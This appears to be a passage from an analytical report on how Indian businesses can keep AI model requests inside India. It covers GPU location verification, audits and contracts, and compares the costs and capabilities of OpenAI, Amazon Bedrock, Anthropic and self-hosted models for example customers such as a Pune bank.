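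Timing alone is vulnerable to a relay, in which a machine near the landmark answers in place of a distant chip. Alpay and Alpay use the fingerprint to prevent this, since the nearby machine would have a different fingerprint. But they compared fingerprints from two different GPU models, which are easier to tell apart than two chips of the same model.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested 24 chips of the same model, the Nvidia H200. Parts of a chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. The landmark chooses a new random starting value each time, so an operator cannot reuse an old answer. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and 100% of the time when they used the better match from two runs.

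It is not yet clear whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move or change temperature, or whether the method works for thousands of chips. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the minimum round trip between Mumbai and Virginia is only about 4% of that, so an operator who made the test run 5% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, could hide a move from Mumbai to Virginia.

To use these methods, the Pune bank would need OpenAI or its cloud supplier to cooperate, because an API customer cannot run its own code on OpenAI's chips. The attested machine would also have to sign something tied to the request, such as a hash of the loan application and the summary, since proof that OpenAI has 5,000 chips in Mumbai would not show that one of them processed the application.

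A US bill could make location checks on AI chips more common in India. The Chip Security Act, which would require them for exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. If it became law, new American chips in Indian data centres might come with the technology for these checks. However, the checks would be meant to help the US government find smuggled chips, and Indian customers would not automatically get the results.

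### Contracts, audits, supplier lists and logs

For now, an Indian customer has to rely mainly on OpenAI's commitments and on auditors. OpenAI's commitment for India appears in a release note, and its standard *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) contains no promise about India, so the customer should put the commitment in its own contract. The contract can require OpenAI to report a misrouted request and pay for the consequences, but it is not a way to detect one.

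**Independent audits.** OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the API as covered by the company's SOC 2 Type 2 audit, in which an outside auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest report runs from July 2025 to June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. That period ended more than four months before the Indian launch, so the audit could not have tested whether Indian requests stayed in India. The bank should ask OpenAI whether the next audit will test this.

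OpenAI's addendum allows a customer to audit the company at most once a year, at the customer's expense, and only to the extent that data protection law requires. Where that law permits, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. The Reserve Bank of India's outsourcing rules require banks to secure audit rights. Those rules may not count as data protection law, so an Indian bank probably needs a separate audit clause.

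An auditor with enough access could test this by sending 500 requests from Pune with unusual reference numbers, then looking for matching records on the Indian machines and checking the outgoing connections. A visit alone is weaker evidence. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors fake servers with copied serial numbers after sending the real ones to China.

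Microsoft's entry in OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026) covers India and 22 other countries, so it cannot show where a particular request was processed. The list is more useful for warning customers of changes. They can subscribe to updates and have 30 days to object to a new supplier. If they and OpenAI cannot resolve the objection, either side may end the affected service.

**Provider logs.** OpenAI could record which data centre handled each request without keeping any of the text, so zero data retention (ZDR) would not prevent it. Its residency documentation does not promise customers such a record. A dishonest provider could falsify the log, but it would still help with honest mistakes, which are more likely. If a faulty update sent requests to Singapore for 20 minutes, a bank could use the log to see which loan applications had left India.

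## Price, model choice and other ways to run a model in India

OpenAI charges 10% more to run GPT-6 Luna in India, which adds little to the bill because the model is cheap. The bigger drawback is that OpenAI's own API offers no stronger model there. A customer that needs one has to buy from another company or run a model itself.

### What a million documents cost

The standard price of GPT-6 Luna is $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Franzen reported that an OpenAI spokesperson said these prices were permanent. OpenAI's API price list also includes Luna at half these rates for Flex, a slower service that the company is winding down.

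OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing of any model it has released since 5 March 2026 and lists no exception for India. The Indian price is therefore $0.11 for input and $0.55 for output.

Suppose the bank in Pune summarises a million documents a month. Each request has 4,000 tokens of input, about eight pages of English, and 500 tokens of output.

| Monthly cost | Without regional processing | In India |
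| --- | --- | --- |
| Input, 4 billion tokens | $400 | $440 |
| Output, 500 million tokens | $250 | $275 |
| Total | $650 | $715 |

The surcharge comes to $65 a month, or about 6,100 rupees. Each summary costs about 0.07 cents. In 2025 an Indian start-up that used GPT-4 for healthcare paperwork was paying about 14 cents a page, against 6 cents for human labour, according to Outlook Business' *Dear Sam Altman, Indian Start-Ups Have A Wishlist For You*. That work was probably harder than summarising, so its cost is not strictly comparable, but token prices are now unlikely to stop a company from summarising documents.

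The bank's caching settings can affect the bill more than the surcharge does. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price to save tokens in the prompt cache for 30 minutes, and a tenth of the input price to reuse them. Because caching is on by default, the bank could pay to save a million loan applications that it will never send again. If the applications had no opening text in common, caching would raise the input cost from $440 to $550.

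If the same lending policy made up 2,500 of the 4,000 tokens each time, the bank could cache only the policy and pay about $193 for input.

OpenAI also bills reasoning tokens, which a model generates before it answers, as output. If Luna used 1,000 reasoning tokens per document, the cost of output would triple to $825. One web search per document would add $10,000, because OpenAI charges $10 per thousand searches.

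Processing in India may add more than 10% to the cost of work that can wait. OpenAI takes 40% off Luna's standard price for eligible background requests that it can finish within eight hours, which would cut the bank's monthly bill outside India to $390. OpenAI does not mention this discount in its release note for India. If Indian projects don't qualify, the bank would pay 83% more to run the job in India, though the difference is only $325 a month.

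Prices have also been falling much faster than 10% a year. Until late July 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 per million input tokens, the same as Anthropic's cheapest model, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI cut this to $0.20 on 30 July, then halved it with GPT-6 Luna in September. Part of the saving came from using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the core code that runs OpenAI's models on GPUs, which helped reduce the cost of serving them by 20%, according to OpenAI (quoted in Willison, 2026).

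### What a customer gives up by using Luna

The same million documents would cost $6,500 with GPT-6.1 Terra, $13,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $52,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's API does not offer processing in India for any of these models.

Some customers would pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that in one of every thousand loan applications, Sol caught a serious omission, such as a second mortgage, that Luna missed. Over a million applications, the bank would pay about $12,300 more and catch 1,000 more omissions, at about $12 each. Almost any lender would accept that price. This error rate is hypothetical, and the bank would have to measure the real one on its own documents.

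OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Sol is more accurate than GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) reports that Luna, at its higher settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a factual accuracy test, while GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as either.

The GDP.pdf benchmark is closer to a bank's work. It tests whether a model can reason over long professional documents and meet detailed criteria for each task. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the highest score, 33.4%, in *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

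If even the best model fully succeeds on only a third of such tasks, a credit officer has to check the original document no matter which model wrote the summary.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* compares the two models on a broader index of reasoning, coding and knowledge. At their highest settings, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 and the older GPT-5.6 Luna scored 52. At their lowest settings, Astra cost $0.46 per task and Luna cost $0.01.

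Luna suits tasks in which a mistake is easy to spot or correct. The bank could use it to summarise a complaint, sort disputes by type, or copy the borrower's name and the loan amount from an application into a form. The bank could check the copied name and amount automatically by searching for them in the application.

Luna is a worse choice for comparing three years of a wholesaler's accounts with its tax filings, or for following suspicious money through several hundred transfers. Each step in such work depends on earlier ones, so errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61% of the time. A model with half that error rate would succeed about 78% of the time.

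The bank could try to get around the limit by having Luna remove names and account numbers in India, then sending the rest to Sol abroad. This might work for internal reports. The digital lender in Jaipur would still have to meet its 24-hour deletion deadline, which also applies to data without names. Luna would also miss some names, and amounts and dates alone can identify a borrower.

Local processing reduces network delay but does not make a slow model fast. Sudarshan Kamath, founder of the Indian start-up smallest.ai, told Outlook Business that replies could take six or seven seconds, when a spoken conversation needs them in less than one. Moving the model from Virginia to Mumbai saves at least 129 milliseconds of travel time, and perhaps twice that on real cables. A smaller, faster model would usually help more.

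### Why OpenAI may have started with a small model

OpenAI has not explained why it chose Luna for India. Amazon began offering GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in India in August but left out the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, and eWeek noted that neither company had given a reason. The explanation below is an inference from how companies run models.

A large model needs more chips than a small one before it can answer a single request. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but Google's Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, has about 31 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. At one byte each, they take up 31 gigabytes, so the whole model fits in the 141 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia H200 chip, with plenty of room for customers' requests. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need at least 15 of these chips for one copy.

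Those chips are economical only if many customers use them at once. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model from its memory, which takes an H200 about 6.5 milliseconds for the 31-gigabyte model. That limits a single request to about 155 tokens per second. But with 100 requests running at once, the chip can produce a token for each of them in about the same time, for a total of up to 15,500 tokens per second.

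The Pune bank's million summaries a month average 193 output tokens per second, about 1% of that figure. Reading the documents would take more of the chip's time, but one chip could still serve several such banks. A large model spread over 16 chips would need far more business to cover its cost. In its first months, the Indian service can serve only customers that want local processing and have OpenAI's approval for zero data retention (ZDR).

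OpenAI also needs spare capacity in case a machine fails. A spare copy of a model that fits on one chip takes one more chip, while a spare copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model takes another 16. Elsewhere OpenAI could send overflow requests to another country, but it has committed to processing Indian requests in India, so it has to keep enough idle chips there to cover both breakdowns and the busiest hour of the day.

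Every new site also adds a security risk, because it gives more people physical or remote access to the machines. Anyone who copied a model's parameters could run it without paying OpenAI and could remove its safeguards. The theft of Luna's parameters would hurt OpenAI much less than the theft of Astra's.

None of these problems makes it impossible to run a large model in India. Anthropic has offered Claude Opus 5, one of its larger models, with processing in India since October. OpenAI went from one model to several in the United Arab Emirates, and one version of its help page lists the whole GPT-5.6 family for ChatGPT there, including Sol. If demand in India grows, OpenAI will have more reason to add a larger model.

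### Computing capacity and the Tata agreement

According to eWeek, OpenAI's agreement with the Tata Group starts with 100 megawatts of computing capacity and includes an option to reach 1 gigawatt. If each AI chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100 megawatts would run about 50,000 chips. That is far more than OpenAI would need to serve a small model to a few hundred Indian companies.

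HyperVault is the data-centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the Tata group's IT company. In September 2026, HyperVault announced it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, according to Business Standard's *TCS selects Hyderabad for HyperVault's 1 GW AI data centre campus* (2026). HyperVault and its partners plan to spend up to 700 billion rupees (about $7.4 billion), according to CNA's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion*. They will build the campus in phases as customers commit to using it.

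Neither report names OpenAI as a tenant of this campus, though the campus and OpenAI's option are both 1 gigawatt. HyperVault describes the campus as a site for AI companies and large cloud providers in general.

GPT-6 Luna cannot be running at the Hyderabad campus today. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Hub Powers 1GW Campus in Hyderabad*, gives a target opening date of 2 June 2028, and HyperVault was still acquiring land in September.

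OpenAI has not disclosed which site runs the November service or who operates it. Neither Mint's *OpenAI goes local in India, enables in-country GPT-6 Luna API inference* (2026) nor Business Standard's launch report names a site or an operator. Both mention the Tata agreement, which could suggest that Tata hosts the service, but Microsoft, OpenAI's only listed cloud supplier in India in July, is a likelier candidate.

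Amazon plans to invest more than $21 billion in cloud infrastructure in India from 2026 to 2030, including more capacity in Mumbai and Hyderabad, and has broken ground on another data centre in Hyderabad, according to eWeek.

### OpenAI's models through Amazon

Amazon Bedrock is a service that lets companies use AI models from several developers on Amazon's machines. Customers have been able to run GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna through it in India since 18 August 2026.

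To keep a request in India, the customer has to choose an Indian "inference profile", a setting that limits where Amazon may send the request. Amazon then uses whichever of its Indian regions has capacity. If Mumbai is full, for example, the request can go to Hyderabad but not to Singapore, according to AWS. Amazon also sells global routing, which may send a request out of the country. GPT-5.6 Sol is available to Indian customers only through global routing.

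The bank would know more about where its loan applications go than with OpenAI's direct service, because Amazon says it is the operator and names the two cities. Bedrock can also save a log of each request and reply in the bank's own storage. The bank could consult these logs if someone stole its access key, and a payments firm could use similar logs to meet its duty to preserve audit logs. The bank would have to protect the logs itself, since they contain the full text of the applications.

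Bedrock's main drawback is that its OpenAI models are a generation old. OpenAI set the price of GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, and Amazon passed that price on to Bedrock customers. A million documents would cost $1,400 at these rates, nearly twice as much as with the newer Luna from OpenAI. The same documents would cost $14,000 with Terra, at $2 and $12. Customers should check whether Amazon charges extra for Indian routing.

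Amazon suggests Terra for writing and reviewing code, and Luna for chatbots and other high-volume services. It also expects banks to build agents on Bedrock that verify customers' identities and prepare regulatory filings.

Terra may not be worth its price for most of this work. In July, Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every setting of Terra, some setting of Luna or Sol did better at no extra cost, or equally well for less. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by only 20%, which strengthened the case for Luna. But Sol does not run in India, so Terra remains useful there for tasks that the older Luna can't do well even at its highest setting.

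### Claude, Gemini and models the customer runs itself

Anthropic's models most directly address Luna's limits. On 5 October 2026, the company made Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 available through Bedrock with processing in India, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock*. The conglomerate Reliance and the financial technology company CRED tested the service before the launch. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main instant-payment network, is building its own AI platform with Claude.

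Opus 5 is much closer in capability to OpenAI's Sol than to Luna. In OpenAI's own computer-use tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.5% at a very high setting and Opus 5 scored 60.3% at a medium one, though Opus cost about five times as much per task. OpenAI had an incentive to choose a comparison that favored its own model, so Opus may be stronger than these scores suggest. A bank that needs a capable agent for fraud cases to run in India can therefore buy one from Anthropic but not directly from OpenAI.

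A bank that used Claude instead of OpenAI's models would pay more for simple work. At Anthropic's list prices, a million documents would cost $6,500 with Haiku 4.5 and $13,000 with Sonnet 5. Anthropic rents data-centre capacity from Amazon (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*), so if Amazon's Indian regions failed, a bank that uses Claude as a substitute for OpenAI's models on Bedrock would lose access to both.

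Microsoft and Google have cloud regions in India and sell AI models through them. Both also sell access that can send requests to other countries, so even a customer with an Indian account has to confirm that the particular model and type of service keep requests in India. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until the end of December 2026, according to Franzen, and twice as much after that. The million documents would cost $4,875 in December and $9,750 in January.

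A customer can also run an open-weight model itself. The developer of such a model has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable chips can run a copy. The customer then chooses the building where the model runs, decides how long to keep each document, and doesn't have to send prompts to an AI company. It can keep using its copy even if the developer later withdraws the model.

Luna's price makes this hard to justify on cost alone. Suppose the bank rents one chip at $2.50 an hour, plus a second in case the first fails. It would pay about $3,650 a month whether it processed one document or a million. Luna in India costs $715 per million documents, so the bank would need to process about five million a month to break even, not counting the pay of the engineers who keep the model running. The Chinese company DeepSeek charges more for its open-weight V4.1 Flash than Luna costs, even though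 it can share its chips among customers around the world. Processing a million documents through DeepSeek's service would cost about $900 at off-peak rates, and the documents would leave India.

Independence is a better reason. When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down two models for almost three weeks in June 2026, the start-up Lindy moved all of its Claude traffic to DeepSeek, according to Aishwarya Lakshmi T. A company can evidently switch that quickly, but this is easier for a start-up than for a bank that has to validate a new model first.

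Models from Indian developers are worth testing for work in Indian languages. OpenAI said in 2025 that it supported 11 Indian languages, but experts told Outlook Business that only a handful worked reasonably well, including Hindi, Tamil and Marathi. Some start-ups used OpenAI's models to turn speech into text and models from Sarvam, an Indian company, to turn text into speech. OpenAI's models have improved a great deal since then, so a customer should compare current versions on its own letters and calls.

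### Which option suits which customer

The prices below are for the same million documents a month. The Bedrock prices are the developers' list prices, which may differ from what Amazon charges in India.

| Option | Models | Operator | Processing in India | Retention | Monthly price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's API | GPT-6 Luna | Not public | Yes, for two endpoints | ZDR required, with exceptions | $715 |
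| OpenAI on Bedrock | GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra | Amazon | Yes, with an Indian profile | Amazon's terms; the customer can keep its own logs | $1,400 with Luna, $14,000 with Terra |
| Anthropic on Bedrock | Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Amazon | Yes, through the Indian endpoint | Amazon's and Anthropic's terms | $6,500 with Haiku, $13,000 with Sonnet |
| Microsoft or Google | Various | Microsoft or Google | Depends on the model and type of service | The provider's terms | $4,875 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, if available in India |
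| Customer's own system | Open-weight or Indian models | The customer or a hosting company | Yes, if the machines are in India | The customer decides | About $3,650 for two rented chips, plus staff |

OpenAI's direct service suits a company that processes a large volume of simple text and doesn't need to know the name of the data centre. The digital lender in Jaipur is a good example because its notes are short and a credit officer reads each one.

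A stockbroker in Mumbai would probably do better with Bedrock. Its regulator requires an approved cloud provider and an audited data centre, and the broker can check both more easily when it knows who runs the machines and in which cities. It would pay more for an older Luna, but the difference is under $700 for a million documents. A company that already keeps its records with Amazon also has a reason to choose Bedrock, since it can reuse its contract and access controls.

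The health insurer in Chennai might use Luna for short claims and Claude Sonnet 5 for difficult ones. If 5% of its files needed Sonnet, a million files would cost about $1,330 a month ($679 for Luna and $650 for Sonnet), and all of them would stay in India. The insurer would need a reliable way to recognise difficult files, and the number of pages might be a good enough first test.

Microsoft's and Google's services make most sense for companies that already have a contract with one of them and can get a written commitment for the model they want. A large company may save more by avoiding a new security review than by switching to a cheaper model.

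The clothing shop in Surat doesn't need any of these arrangements. If it sent 2,000 complaints of the same length each month, Luna would cost it about $1.30 through the ordinary address, and the Indian surcharge would add 13 cents. The time it spent getting OpenAI's approval for ZDR would be worth far more than the surcharge.

Running its own model suits an organisation that cannot let a foreign company cut off its service, such as a defence supplier or a refiner in Nayara Energy's position. The Pune bank could use Luna every day and keep a small open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback. Every few months, it could run the same 500 old loan applications through both models to see how many more errors its credit officers would have to catch if it lost access to Luna.
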